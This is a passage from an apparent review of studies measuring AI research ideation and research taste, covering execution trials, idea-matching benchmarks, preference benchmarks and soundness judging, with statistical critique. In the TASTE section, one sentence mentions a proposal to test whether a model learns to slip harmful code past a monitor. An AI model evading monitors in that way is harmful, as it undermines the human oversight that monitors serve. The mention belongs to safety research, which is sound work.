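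It's hard to say how much of this failure is due to the idea itself. The proposal didn't specify how to turn a position on the map into a correction, so the researcher had to supply a formula. The formula subtracts e^(−*αd*) from the stated confidence, where *d* is the distance to the nearest known question and *α* is 1,100 at the best setting. At a distance of 0.01, the correction is below 0.00002. The map therefore changes almost nothing unless a new question lies nearly on top of a known one, which may be why its results are so close to those of temperature scaling. A better formula might have tested the idea more fairly, but omitting the most important step is also a weakness of the proposal.

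Some human ideas failed too. One human proposal had a model break mathematics problems into smaller tasks and look up solutions to similar tasks, and GPT-4's accuracy on competition problems dropped from 58% to 43%. In this case the first reviewers had expected a poor result. They predicted an effectiveness score of 3.0, and the project received 2.6. Another human proposal makes a model appear ignorant of dangerous subjects by diverting questions about them to a component that gives useless answers. Its effectiveness score rose from 4.0 to 7.0 after it was carried out.

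### Explanations for the larger fall

One possible explanation is that execution removed the most attractive part of some AI ideas. Six of the 24 AI ideas called for people to judge the model's output, and in all six the researcher used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. None of the human ideas lost a human evaluation this way. One of the AI ideas was about adapting answers to different cultures. A first-round reviewer had called its planned study with native speakers a possible major contribution. A second-round reviewer complained that without human judges nobody could tell whether the answers had improved.

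Si and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the analysis without the six ideas. The AI ideas still fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores, and the difference grew slightly, for example from 1.83 to 1.87 for effectiveness. The lost evaluations therefore cannot explain the gap, although proposing studies that nobody can afford is also a failure of judgement.

The comments suggest that many first-round reviewers assumed the method would work. One reviewer of an AI idea for reducing social bias wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict", and then described what the paper would be worth if the experiments succeeded. In the second round, almost every reviewer discussed the results. One gave a low overall score to an AI idea for making answers more empathetic because it did little better than asking the model to be empathetic.

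This explains why scores fall, but not why the AI ideas fell further, since human ideas also benefited from the assumption of success. The AI ideas may have benefited more from that assumption. The first reviewers expected only modest gains from many of the human proposals, whereas an unfamiliar method can look very promising until somebody tries it. The generator's tournament also favoured ideas that looked good before anyone had tested them. Scores for human proposals might have fallen just as far if somebody had picked the most attractive ones from a pool of hundreds.

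Reviewers also judged experimental rigour much more closely once they could see the experiments. They noticed missing comparisons with well-known methods, unusual measures of success and heavy computing requirements. The first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked these problems. The AI projects scored 4.73 for soundness and the human ones 5.38. Since no one scored soundness at the proposal stage, we cannot tell whether the AI plans were less rigorous from the start or lost rigour during execution.

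The fall in novelty is the hardest to explain, because running an experiment does not make a method less original. The second reviewers had about 52 minutes per review, compared with half an hour for the first reviewers, and a finished paper that discussed related work. They may have recognised earlier versions of the AI ideas that the first reviewers missed, which would fit the copying that Gupta and Pruthi found in the same generator's output. Disappointing results may also have lowered the novelty scores. Ideas that lost more points for effectiveness also tended to lose more for novelty, with a correlation of 0.43.

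*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) presents the two Stanford studies as a chain of questions and results. It concludes from the analysis that the researchers' changes did not cause the gap, and that the gap comes from the ideas and their judges. The analysis without the six ideas supports the first conclusion for one kind of change, the loss of human evaluations. The second conclusion also requires that both groups of ideas were executed equally well and reviewed equally fairly.

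### Unequal effort, dropouts and new reviewers

The researchers with AI ideas worked 94 hours on average, about a sixth less than the 113 hours worked by those with human ideas. Si and colleagues attribute the gap to ordinary variation in a small sample. The group with AI ideas also reported knowing its topics better, and reviewers gave both groups' code the same average score, 3.58 out of 5. Still, some of the difference in soundness could come from less work rather than worse ideas.

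Sixty-six people started and 43 finished. One of the 23 who dropped out had the idea that was too vague to use, and according to Si and colleagues the others left for personal reasons. But busy people are probably quicker to give up on a project that is going badly. That would remove some of the worst ideas from the results, so the true gap is larger than the measured one if this happened more often with AI ideas, and smaller if it happened more often with human ideas.

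The before and after scores also come from different rounds of reviewing. A change in attitude towards either AI or human ideas between rounds could distort the comparison, although a general change in strictness would cancel out. For example, researchers who read more and more machine-written text during 2024 and 2025 might have grown tired of its style and marked down the AI ideas. Opinions can shift even when the reviewers stay the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tested this by having scientists rate AI-generated ideas in two sessions, with one human idea repeated in both as a control. The Stanford trial had no similar control, such as having the second reviewers rescore a few unexecuted proposals.

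Blinding may have failed for some projects. The printed copy of the paper on confidence mapping names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the source of the idea in its acknowledgements. Its author did not know the idea's source while working on the project and probably added the note after the reviews, because Si and colleagues asked for this disclosure in any published version. If the reviewers saw the note, they did not review that project blind.

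### Prompting research and newer models

All 43 ideas concern prompting, and Si and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to research that involves training models or collecting large datasets. Prompting ideas may also be unusually hard to judge in advance, because small changes in wording can affect the results and there is little theory for predicting which changes will help.

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated economics research with research by people. The AI work was 2.23 standard deviations behind in idea quality and 0.90 behind in execution. This supports the Stanford trial's finding that ideas are a serious weakness, but AI systems also carried out the ideas here, so the comparison does not show how the same ideas would have turned out if people had carried them out.

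The AI ideas in the trial came from a 2024 model, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with a newer one. Later models may well propose better ideas. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), The AI Scientist's papers score higher with more recent underlying models. However, an automated reviewer gave those scores, and the system carried out its own ideas, so the improvement could come from better code or writing rather than better ideas.

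Cost is one likely reason the study has not been repeated. At the stated rates, the 43 projects and their reviews cost roughly $120,000, excluding computing. Si and colleagues suggest that research agents could eventually carry out the projects, but in 2025 they considered the available agents too unreliable for open-ended work.

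## Comparison with the research that people went on to do

Carrying out ideas takes months, so some studies compare a model's ideas with what researchers did next. They give a model papers published before a certain date, have it propose research, and check whether later papers contain the same ideas. This needs no new experiments, and anyone can repeat it each year with new papers.

### Matching proposals to a year of papers

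For IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues let research agents search papers from before 2026 and read their abstracts. The papers covered four areas, with between 30,000 and 95,000 papers in each: machine learning systems (making models cheaper to train and run), code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The later research used for comparison consists of 11,566 papers from January to August 2026. Language models helped with some of these papers, but people decided to release them.

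Each agent had 20 steps to search, plan and revise before submitting one proposal. Six models wrote 300 proposals per area under each of four sets of instructions, which makes 28,800. Further runs bring the total to more than 90,000. Most of the six are small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

The first score, citation matching, measures whether proposals build on the same literature as the later papers. For each pair of proposal and paper, it divides the number of older works that both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. If a proposal cites 20 works, a paper cites 25 and they share five, the result is 5/40, or 12.5%. Zhong and colleagues find the closest paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each paper, then average each set of results. They combine the two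 averages with a harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low. Three hundred proposals on one narrow topic would therefore score low even if each closely matched some paper, because most papers would have no close proposal.

The second score, idea matching, compares the ideas themselves. A language model summarises every abstract in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, a search program finds the five most similar proposals, and a language-model judge decides for each part whether any of them matches. Rarer matches count for more. Each part has weight −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that part. Among papers on machine learning systems, 43% match on motivation and 4% on approach, so the weights are 1.2 and 4.6. When three people checked 40 pairs, the judge agreed with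 their majority 87.5% of the time on problems and approaches, but only 70% on motivations.

Two research papers are rarely the same, so a perfect score is unrealistic. Zhong and colleagues therefore also compare the 2026 papers with one another and call the result the human level. This level is 16% to 21% for citations and 11% to 14% for ideas, depending on the area. The models reach about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% of it on ideas. No model reaches half of the human level on either score, in any area or with any instructions.

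The comparison favours the researchers in two ways. First, each 2026 paper could match any of the 1,135 to 5,187 other papers in its area, but only 300 proposals from a model. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of this by having two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, up to 17 times the original number. Matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level. Second, the researchers had newer information. An author writing in June 2026 could respond to a paper from February, while the agents' library ended in December. This advantage remains because nobody can reconstruct what each author had read. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models with one another than for measuring how far a model is from a researcher.

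Giving the agents more context did little to close the gap. Agents worked from one of four sets of instructions. The first gave no direction, the second assigned each agent a topic, and the third listed the most common tasks and methods of 2025 and how many papers used each. The fourth assigned topics and also let agents read proposals from an earlier round. Assigning topics made the proposals much more varied, and four of the six models then cited more diverse literature than the human authors did, up to three times as diverse. Idea matching hardly changed. The list of common tasks and methods helped least, and came last on citation matching in 19 of 24 comparisons.

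Memory of the 2026 papers doesn't seem to have helped either. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has a stated cutoff of March 2026, so it could have seen papers from the first three months but not the later ones. Relative to the human level, its ideas matched the earlier papers better than the later ones in nine of 16 comparisons, about as many as we would expect by chance.

### Problems and approaches

The agents matched human papers on problems and motivations far more often than on approaches and plans. The table shows the share of the 5,188 papers on machine learning systems that had a match on each part, averaged over the four sets of instructions.

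| Compared with the 2026 papers | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.4% | 19.9% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

One of the closest matches concerns mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each word. On a device with little memory, most experts stay in slow storage, and fetching them takes time. *ReMoE*, a 2026 paper, retrains the router, the component that picks the experts, to favour those it has used recently. One proposal from Qwen3.8-27B described almost the same method. Another from the same model was to leave the router unchanged and predict from the topic of the user's request which experts to fetch in advance. Both proposals matched the paper on problem and motivation, but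 only the first matched it on approach and plan.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is turning a known problem into a concrete approach. The table supports this only in part. Approaches are more specific than problems, so even human papers rarely share them. Relative to the human level, DeepSeek-V4-Flash falls further behind on approaches and plans, but it also misses more than nine in ten of the problems that human papers share. In automated research, Llama 4 Scout shows the reverse pattern, averaging 49% of the human level on approaches and 29% on problems.

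The main evidence that models find the right directions comes from a separate analysis of human papers and DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposals in automated research. It labels the tasks and methods in each document. Weighted by how often human papers use each label, agents that could read earlier proposals missed only 5.5% of the task labels and 8.9% of the method labels. But they missed half of the combinations of task and method. Even this result overstates the agents' coverage, because their proposals had twice as many combinations per document as the human papers.

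### Choosing between two future directions

Trehan and Chopra give the model a project's goal, the hypotheses already tested and their main results, then ask it to choose between the project's own next step and one borrowed from a similar paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote both options in the same style and checked that the borrowed one was plausible and distinct. One project trained a search agent to answer questions from biomedical papers. Its own next step was to give the agent scientists' tools, such as a way to follow citations. The borrowed option was to let human experts approve or redirect the agent's decisions.

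Each of the eight models saw all 80 pairs in both orders. They chose the authors' option both times on 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, chose the borrowed option both times on 15.0% to 36.2%, and changed their answer with the order on the rest. The table shows the two extremes, and its last column gives the share of consistent choices that agreed with the authors.

| Model | Authors' option both times | Other option both times | Choice changed | Agreement when consistent |
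|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 56% |

Llama's consistent choices are hardly better than a coin toss.

A simple rule based on text similarity would have scored higher than them all. Trehan and Chopra measured how similar each option's text was to the project description, and the authors' option was the more similar one in 64 of the 80 pairs. Always picking the more similar option would therefore score 80%, even with order-swapped scoring. This works because authors describe their next steps in terms of their own project, while the other option was written for a different one. The rule involves no assessment of which direction is worth pursuing, so a high score on this test could come from recognising which text belongs with the project.

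However, the models do not seem to have relied on this rule, since similarity made little difference to how often they disagreed with the authors. In a simple count over all eight models, they consistently chose the borrowed option in 25% of cases where the authors' option was more similar to the project and in 30% of cases where it was less similar.

The models also tended to disagree with the authors on the same pairs. At least four of the eight models consistently preferred the borrowed option on 24 pairs, whereas we would expect about 11 such pairs if the models had disagreed independently at their average rate. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, both consistently preferred the borrowed option on 26% of all pairs. The models may have common preferences that differ from the authors', or some of the borrowed options may be better.

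In one common disagreement, the authors recommended building data, benchmarks or tools, while the model preferred a new method. In another, the authors wanted to apply or extend a method, while the model preferred to test whether it worked more widely. For example, one paper introduced a more efficient way to adapt language models, and its authors wanted to integrate it into existing software. GPT-5.2 Pro dismissed this as engineering and chose to test the method's generality, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the authors. These counts cannot establish a general preference because they leave out the pairs on which models agreed with the authors.

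Trehan and Chopra also asked seven of the models to predict what the authors would choose, using the pairs on which each model had consistently picked the borrowed option. The models still predicted the borrowed option in 73% of these cases, and only 7% of the time did they switch to the authors' option in both orders. Many of the disagreements may therefore be failures to predict the authors' choice rather than deliberate departures from it.

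A small pilot with people gave a similar level of agreement. Ten participants judged 23 of the pairs and chose the authors' direction in 58 of 95 answers (61.1%). Six of the ten had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and their median experience in machine learning was three years. The standard error is at least five points, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost no preference for the authors' direction to about 71% agreement. On eight of the 23 pairs, most participants preferred the borrowed direction. Each person saw a pair in one order only, so the fair comparison is with the models' ordinary accuracy, which works out at 55% to 76%. But the participants judged only a filtered subset of the 80 pairs that the models answered, so we can't say who agreed with the authors more.

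### A narrower range of ideas

A model might propose ideas that are each sensible but all of the same kind. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) checked for this using 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired it and gave their titles and abstracts to nine models. Each model wrote a new idea with a motivation and a method.

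A language model sorted the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method. The need to connect separate lines of work was the main motivation for 12.1% of the human ideas, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ideas. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest of the nine models to the human papers' mix of motivations, but 35% of its ideas would have to be relabeled to match it.

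The task probably encouraged this. Chen and colleagues gave the models a handful of papers and asked them to find gaps across them, which makes combining the papers a natural answer. A model had selected the abstracts by working backwards from the human researchers' finished paper, so the researchers had not started from them. The comparison would be fairer if researchers also wrote new ideas from the same abstracts.

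The agents in IdeaTaste, which did their own literature searches, were repetitive in other ways. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had no assigned topic within automated research, 27% of its method labels were for building benchmarks, compared with 7% for the human papers. At least 99% of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's proposals were for new methods, in every area and under every set of instructions. Both studies therefore found a narrow range of ideas, but the kind of idea that a model repeats depends on the model and the task.

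This is hard to notice from a single proposal, as it was with the repeated seed ideas of 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas in the study by Chen and colleagues scored 2.60 out of 3 for identifying a precise obstacle, slightly above the human average of 2.56, but their overall mix still differed from that of the human ideas.

### How much help a model needs

In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) measure how much help a model needs to arrive at the idea of a particular later paper. Their method resembles Twenty Questions. The model writes a multiple-choice question and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the paper and picks an answer, but gives no other information. An answer with assigned probability *p* counts as −log₂ *p* bits of help, so an answer given a 50% probability counts as one bit and one given 12.5% counts as three. The game ends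 when a language-model judge rates the model's idea as essentially the same as the paper's.

The total number of bits also gives a lower bound on how likely the model is to find the idea without help. Suppose the model gave three answers probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, and the judge always accepts the resulting idea. The answers take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. If the model had no guide and drew its answers at random with those probabilities, it would draw these three with probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125 = 1/64, which is 2⁻⁶. In general, a total of *K* bits means that the model can produce the idea unaided with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ. The true probability may be higher, because other answers could lead to the same idea and a better guide might find a route that takes fewer bits.

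The test used 87 papers from May to September 2026 that had topped the daily ranking on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and papers. Wen and colleagues excluded papers that any of the models recognised from the title. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 needed the fewest bits, with a median of 69.9, almost tied with Opus 5 (70.4) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (71.6). The open model GLM 5.3 needed a median of 102.4 bits.

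A result of 69.9 bits guarantees only about a one in 10²¹ chance of predicting the paper. Predicting any one paper would be very hard for a researcher too, because it is one of an enormous number that someone might have written. Without a human figure for comparison, we can't tell whether 70 bits is a lot.

The bit counts show what kind of help the models needed. One target was *SkillNet*, a shared library of skills for AI agents. Fable 5 located the research field after 11.9 bits and arrived at a library of reusable skills after 32.8. By 48.2 bits it had described a shared library in which a language model checks contributions, and a more lenient judge accepted this as the right direction. The stricter judge was satisfied at 64.1 bits, when Fable 5 added a scheme for organising the skills.

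For the 74 papers it recovered, Opus 5 needed an average of 56.8 bits of help to find the direction and a further 15.4 bits to find the central mechanism. Most of the help therefore went into choosing the direction. This seems to contradict the conclusion of Zhong and colleagues that approaches are the main difficulty, but the two tests have different requirements. In IdeaTaste, a model can get credit for any problem that some paper in the area addresses, while here it must find the direction of one particular paper. The 15.4 bits is also a substantial amount, corresponding to a guaranteed chance of about one in 43,000 of finding the mechanism once the direction is known.

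A model's later training can make a large difference. GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share a base model, but on a separate set of 40 papers the median number of bits needed to find the direction fell from 100.6 for GLM 5.2 to 53.4 for GLM 5.3. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not measure whether a model can identify which ideas work. A model that could generate every plausible paper in a field would do well even if it could not judge which ones to pursue.

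### Poor taste or missed opportunities

All these comparisons treat what researchers did as the standard. A proposal that no one pursued may be a bad idea, but it may also be a good one that everyone missed. A laboratory looking for ideas might prefer such a proposal, since it would gain little from a project that another group will publish in three months. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that low matching does not by itself mean low quality, but in the main text they conclude from a blind review by experts that it reflects a deficit in taste.

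Eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026, and each document received two reviews. Half of the documents in each group had a match in the other group. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with a match | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Human, without a match | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
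| AI, with a match | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| AI, without a match | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

The AI proposals without a match have the lowest expected success, which is the main evidence that they are weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. But their overall rating is only 1.3 points below that of the matched proposals. The difference in expected success is larger, at 7.6 points, but still uncertain, because its standard error is about four points if individual proposals' scores typically vary by 20 points around their group's average. For human papers, having no match made little difference to the ratings.

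A more serious problem with comparing AI proposals to human papers is that the reviewers saw each document's abstract, and the abstract of a finished paper often includes its results. The abstract of *ReMoE*, for example, reports that the method improved the reuse of experts by 26%. This gives reviewers good reason to expect success, while a proposal has no results yet to give them that confidence. The difference may explain much of the 20-point gap in expected success between the two groups. The reviewers also identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so the review was hardly blind.

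The results for individual models also suggest that matching human ideas is different from proposing good ones. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but had by far the lowest overall rating, at 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had one of the lowest matching scores but the highest rating of the six, at 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness and contribution. One possible reason is that vague proposals are easier to match, because the judge has instructions to ignore differences in the level of detail.

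The unmatched proposals at least do not simply repeat old ideas. In automated research, Zhong and colleagues compared proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash with papers published up to 2025. The proposals overlapped with those papers by 4% to 6%, depending on the instructions, while human papers from 2026 overlapped by 10%. Part of the human overlap comes from research groups continuing their own earlier work.

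The expert review judges quality, which matching cannot do, but it is still a forecast. In the trial by Si and colleagues, experts' scores for expected effectiveness hardly predicted how effective the finished projects would be. To find out whether models generate promising ideas that researchers miss, a study team would have to carry out a random sample of unmatched proposals, along with matched ones and human proposals from the same date, without knowing which were which. The human proposals would have to be untested plans, since researchers are more likely to publish projects that succeeded.

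## Agreement with experts who judge research proposals

The reviews described so far test how well models generate ideas. Expert reviews can also test how well a model judges proposals, by checking whether it prefers the ones that the experts prefer. The highest score a model can get depends on how much the experts agree with each other.

Reviewers in the 2024 Stanford study by Si and colleagues agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. The study split each proposal's reviewers at random into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the proposals, and checked whether the other half's scores sorted those proposals the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, on a balanced measure where guessing gives 50%. The comparable figures for conference reviewing are 66% to 72%, perhaps because reviewers of a finished paper can see its results.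 The best language-model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing proposals in pairs, agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time. The two quarters contain only about 70 proposals, so the three-point difference is too small to show whether the model or a second group of reviewers better predicts reviewers' judgments.

### Collecting preferences for TASTE

For TASTE, Baig and colleagues looked for pairs of proposals on which experts do agree. They started from 93 proposals written by researchers for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have led to these proposals and wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of selection left three proposals for each of 45 questions. One proposal was to test whether a model gets better at slipping harmful code past a monitor after reading transcripts of its own earlier work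 under that monitor.

Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the 135 proposals. Four researchers rated the proposals for each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time researcher), and reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The table shows how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal for a question.

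| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, which made up about a fifth of the comparisons after discussion. That rise, from 59% to 68%, is only about one standard error. The evidence is better for proposals on different questions that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart, where agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 79% afterwards. Averaging the two partners' original scores didn't produce this increase, so the conversation itself probably helped.

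### How the 77% is estimated

Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher had strong confidence in both ratings after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they also limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The two proposals answer the same question in 18 pairs and different questions in the other 74.

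The label for each pair is the preference of that one confident researcher. To estimate how often others would agree, Baig and colleagues use the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the confident researcher. Suppose the confident researcher scored proposal A 4 and proposal B 2. Two other researchers scored A 4 and 2, and another two scored B 3 and 1. Drawing one of these other scores for each proposal gives four equally likely comparisons: 4 against 3, 4 against 1, 2 against 3, and 2 against 1. Three of the four favour A, so agreement on this pair is 75%. Ties do not count, which leaves 85 pairs with an average agreement of 77%.

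The scores for A and B often come from different people, because no single researcher rated all the proposals. If a strict researcher scores A and a lenient one scores B, B may win for that reason alone. In their blog post on the benchmark, Baig and colleagues also report 83% using the more usual method, which takes both scores from the same person. But only 50 of the 92 pairs have another researcher who rated both proposals, so some of the difference between 77% and 83% may come from the choice of pairs and not from the method.

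Both figures are approximate. With 85 pairs, two standard errors are about nine points. The result also depends on which pairs are dropped to meet the ten-pair limit, and dropping them at random gave anything from 70% to 82%. Only six of the ten researchers supplied labels, and two of them supplied 65 of the 92. The other four researchers' scores helped to check those labels.

### How the models scored

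Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. They averaged each model's stated probabilities over both orders of the two proposals and over prompts with and without the original questions, so guessing scores 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 (59%) and Grok 4.5 (58%). Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%, and Opus 4.6, which had written the proposals, scored 45%. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so only Fable 5 is above chance, and only narrowly.

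Fable 5's lead could also be luck. A model guessing at random would score 60% or more on 92 pairs about 4% of the time, so if 19 models guessed independently, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one scored that high. The 19 models averaged 52%. The ranking also changes with the instructions. In the main test, models predict a particular researcher's score. When they were told to use their own judgement instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

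Fable 5's score rose with the amount of reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, which is one reason to think it has some real ability. Its score rose by the same amount when it rated proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both tests.

With the questions visible, Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals that answer different questions, not far below the researchers' 76%, but only 31% on the 18 pairs that share a question. Both the researchers and the models had instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered its question. The models' explanations still relied mainly on that criterion in 42% of cases for pairs that share a question, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 points. Baig and colleagues take the 69% as a sign that future models could close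 the gap. Taken alone, that score is clearly above chance, but it is the best result among many models and subsets, and Fable 5 scored only 61% on the same pairs when the questions were hidden.

A further analysis by Baig and colleagues suggests that models and researchers disagree because they weigh importance and novelty differently. Five models compared the proposals in each pair separately for importance, tractability and novelty. The models usually chose the proposal they judged more important (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but their judgements of importance correlated only weakly with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models judged more novel (0.36 to 0.51), yet novelty hardly affected the models' own choices.

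Giving the models examples of the researchers' earlier ratings had mixed effects. With the rating instructions and the examples, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on simple rules about which techniques a researcher liked.

### Effects of filtering and discussion

The filters remove close calls, which should make the test easier for both people and models, so the 77% is an estimate for clear cases. Across all proposals, including those the researchers felt unsure about, their agreement was near chance. A model that scored 77% on TASTE might not be useful in the ordinary case, where two proposals look about equally good.

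The filters may also favour the researchers. Baig and colleagues justified the filters by showing that they raised agreement in the same data, so part of the 77% could be due to chance in the selection, which would not raise the models' scores. The gap is also sensitive to four proposals that appear ten times each. Without them, 52 pairs remain, on which the researchers agree about 70% of the time and Fable 5 scores 62%. An eight-point gap on so few pairs could easily be chance.

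A reader objected in an online discussion of the benchmark that the researchers could revise their judgements after talking to a colleague and the models could not. Since the researchers agreed no better than chance before these discussions, the reader questioned the conclusion that models do worse than human researchers. The developers accepted both facts and said it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. They had not simulated a discussion between models because they expected a reasoning model to use the same computing time better by thinking alone. The reader still wanted the published conclusion changed, and asked whether debate between several models might be the main thing missing.

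The objection is a good one, because before discussion even confident preferences with a two-point gap agreed only 59% of the time when the proposals addressed different questions. That is about the same as Fable 5's overall score. The two figures come from different pairs, so they do not show that Fable 5 equals a researcher working alone, but they give no sign that it is worse. No one has tested whether models would gain from discussion.

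Another reader thought that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a proper chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. A separate objection was that Anthropic could use such a benchmark to train better research taste in general, which would speed up all AI research, not just safety research. The developers replied that progress on one such test probably transfers poorly to others, since otherwise models would already be much stronger. They acknowledged that transfer might improve.

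### Preferences across computer science

TASTE is small and covers one field. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected over 6,000 comparisons from 105 computer science researchers. For each comparison, language models and research agents receive the titles and abstracts of the works cited in a published paper, and each writes a proposal for a new method. A researcher then reads two of the proposals without knowing their source and chooses the one they would rather invest time and resources in. They also compare the two on four narrower qualities, and may declare a tie or reject both.

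The 14 models that wrote proposals also served as judges. The table compares their agreement with the researchers' choices to the agreement between researchers, which was measured on the 3,888 comparisons that at least two researchers made.

| Quality | Agreement between researchers | Lowest-scoring judge | Highest-scoring judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 56.8% | 59.5% | 72.6% |
| Novelty | 54.4% | 60.0% | 68.5% |
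| Feasibility | 53.8% | 54.9% | 64.6% |
| Significance | 56.5% | 56.3% | 65.7% |
| Specificity | 55.9% | 58.8% | 69.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models cannot yet reliably reproduce expert preferences, but in their results almost every judge agreed with a researcher more often than a second researcher did. This can happen because people's choices are noisy. If each researcher independently has a 68% chance of choosing the more popular proposal, two researchers agree 0.68² + 0.32², or about 56%, of the time. A judge that always picked the more popular proposal would agree with each of them 68% of the time.

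The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored higher than that, so the two kinds of figure are probably based on different ways of counting ties or on different pairs. Chen and colleagues also report a chance-corrected agreement between researchers (Krippendorff's alpha) of about 0.6. This is hard to reconcile with raw agreement of 57% when only about one comparison in ten is a tie. If the researchers agree as much as the alpha suggests, the judges have more room to improve than the 57% suggests.

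Models are weakest on feasibility, where only three of the 14 exceed 60%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models fail to spot plans that look plausible but would not work. The experts also agree with each other least on feasibility, so part of the models' low score must come from inconsistent labels.

A judge could do fairly well here just by favouring detailed proposals. The highest-rated systems wrote full plans with formulas and algorithms, while the lowest-rated ones often wrote little more than an abstract. Between systems with similar ratings, researchers chose the longer proposal 55.8% of the time and judges 58.9%. Favouring detail may be reasonable, since a detailed plan is easier to carry out, but detail is a poor guide to whether the research question is worth asking.

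Writing good proposals and judging them seem to be separate abilities. GPT-5.1 wrote the proposals that researchers liked best, but its agreement with them as a judge was an unremarkable 64.3%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best judge and only tenth of 24 systems as a writer. (Its score may be less secure than the others', because Chen and colleagues could not include it when they later retested 11 judges with the proposals in the opposite order. GPT-4o kept its choice in only 45% of those cases, and the other ten in 71% to 93%.)

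### Approval of unsound proposals

Comparing two proposals produces a winner even if both are bad, but a laboratory must also decide whether a proposal is worth running. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reject unsound proposals, meaning those whose experiments could not properly test their hypothesis.

The proposals come from 1,099 papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and experiment plan and left out the results. A proposal counts as sound if the reviewers' average score for soundness was at least 3 and as unsound if it was at most 2. The dataset excludes papers in between. Twelve models classified every proposal, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one with instructions to reject unless the evidence of rigour was clear. The last column averages the share of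 sound proposals that the models approved and the share of unsound ones that they rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

| Prompt | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 59% |
| Strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 58% |

Ho and colleagues call the first result an optimism bias. The strict prompt removes most of the wrong approvals, but it also makes the models reject nearly two thirds of the sound proposals. Balanced accuracy hardly changes, so the prompt mainly raises the threshold for approval and does not help the models tell good proposals from bad ones. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 had the highest balanced accuracy under the standard prompt, at 70%, but rejected every proposal under the strict one. A rule that approves proposals above a certain length has a balanced accuracy of 61%, slightly better than the average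 model.

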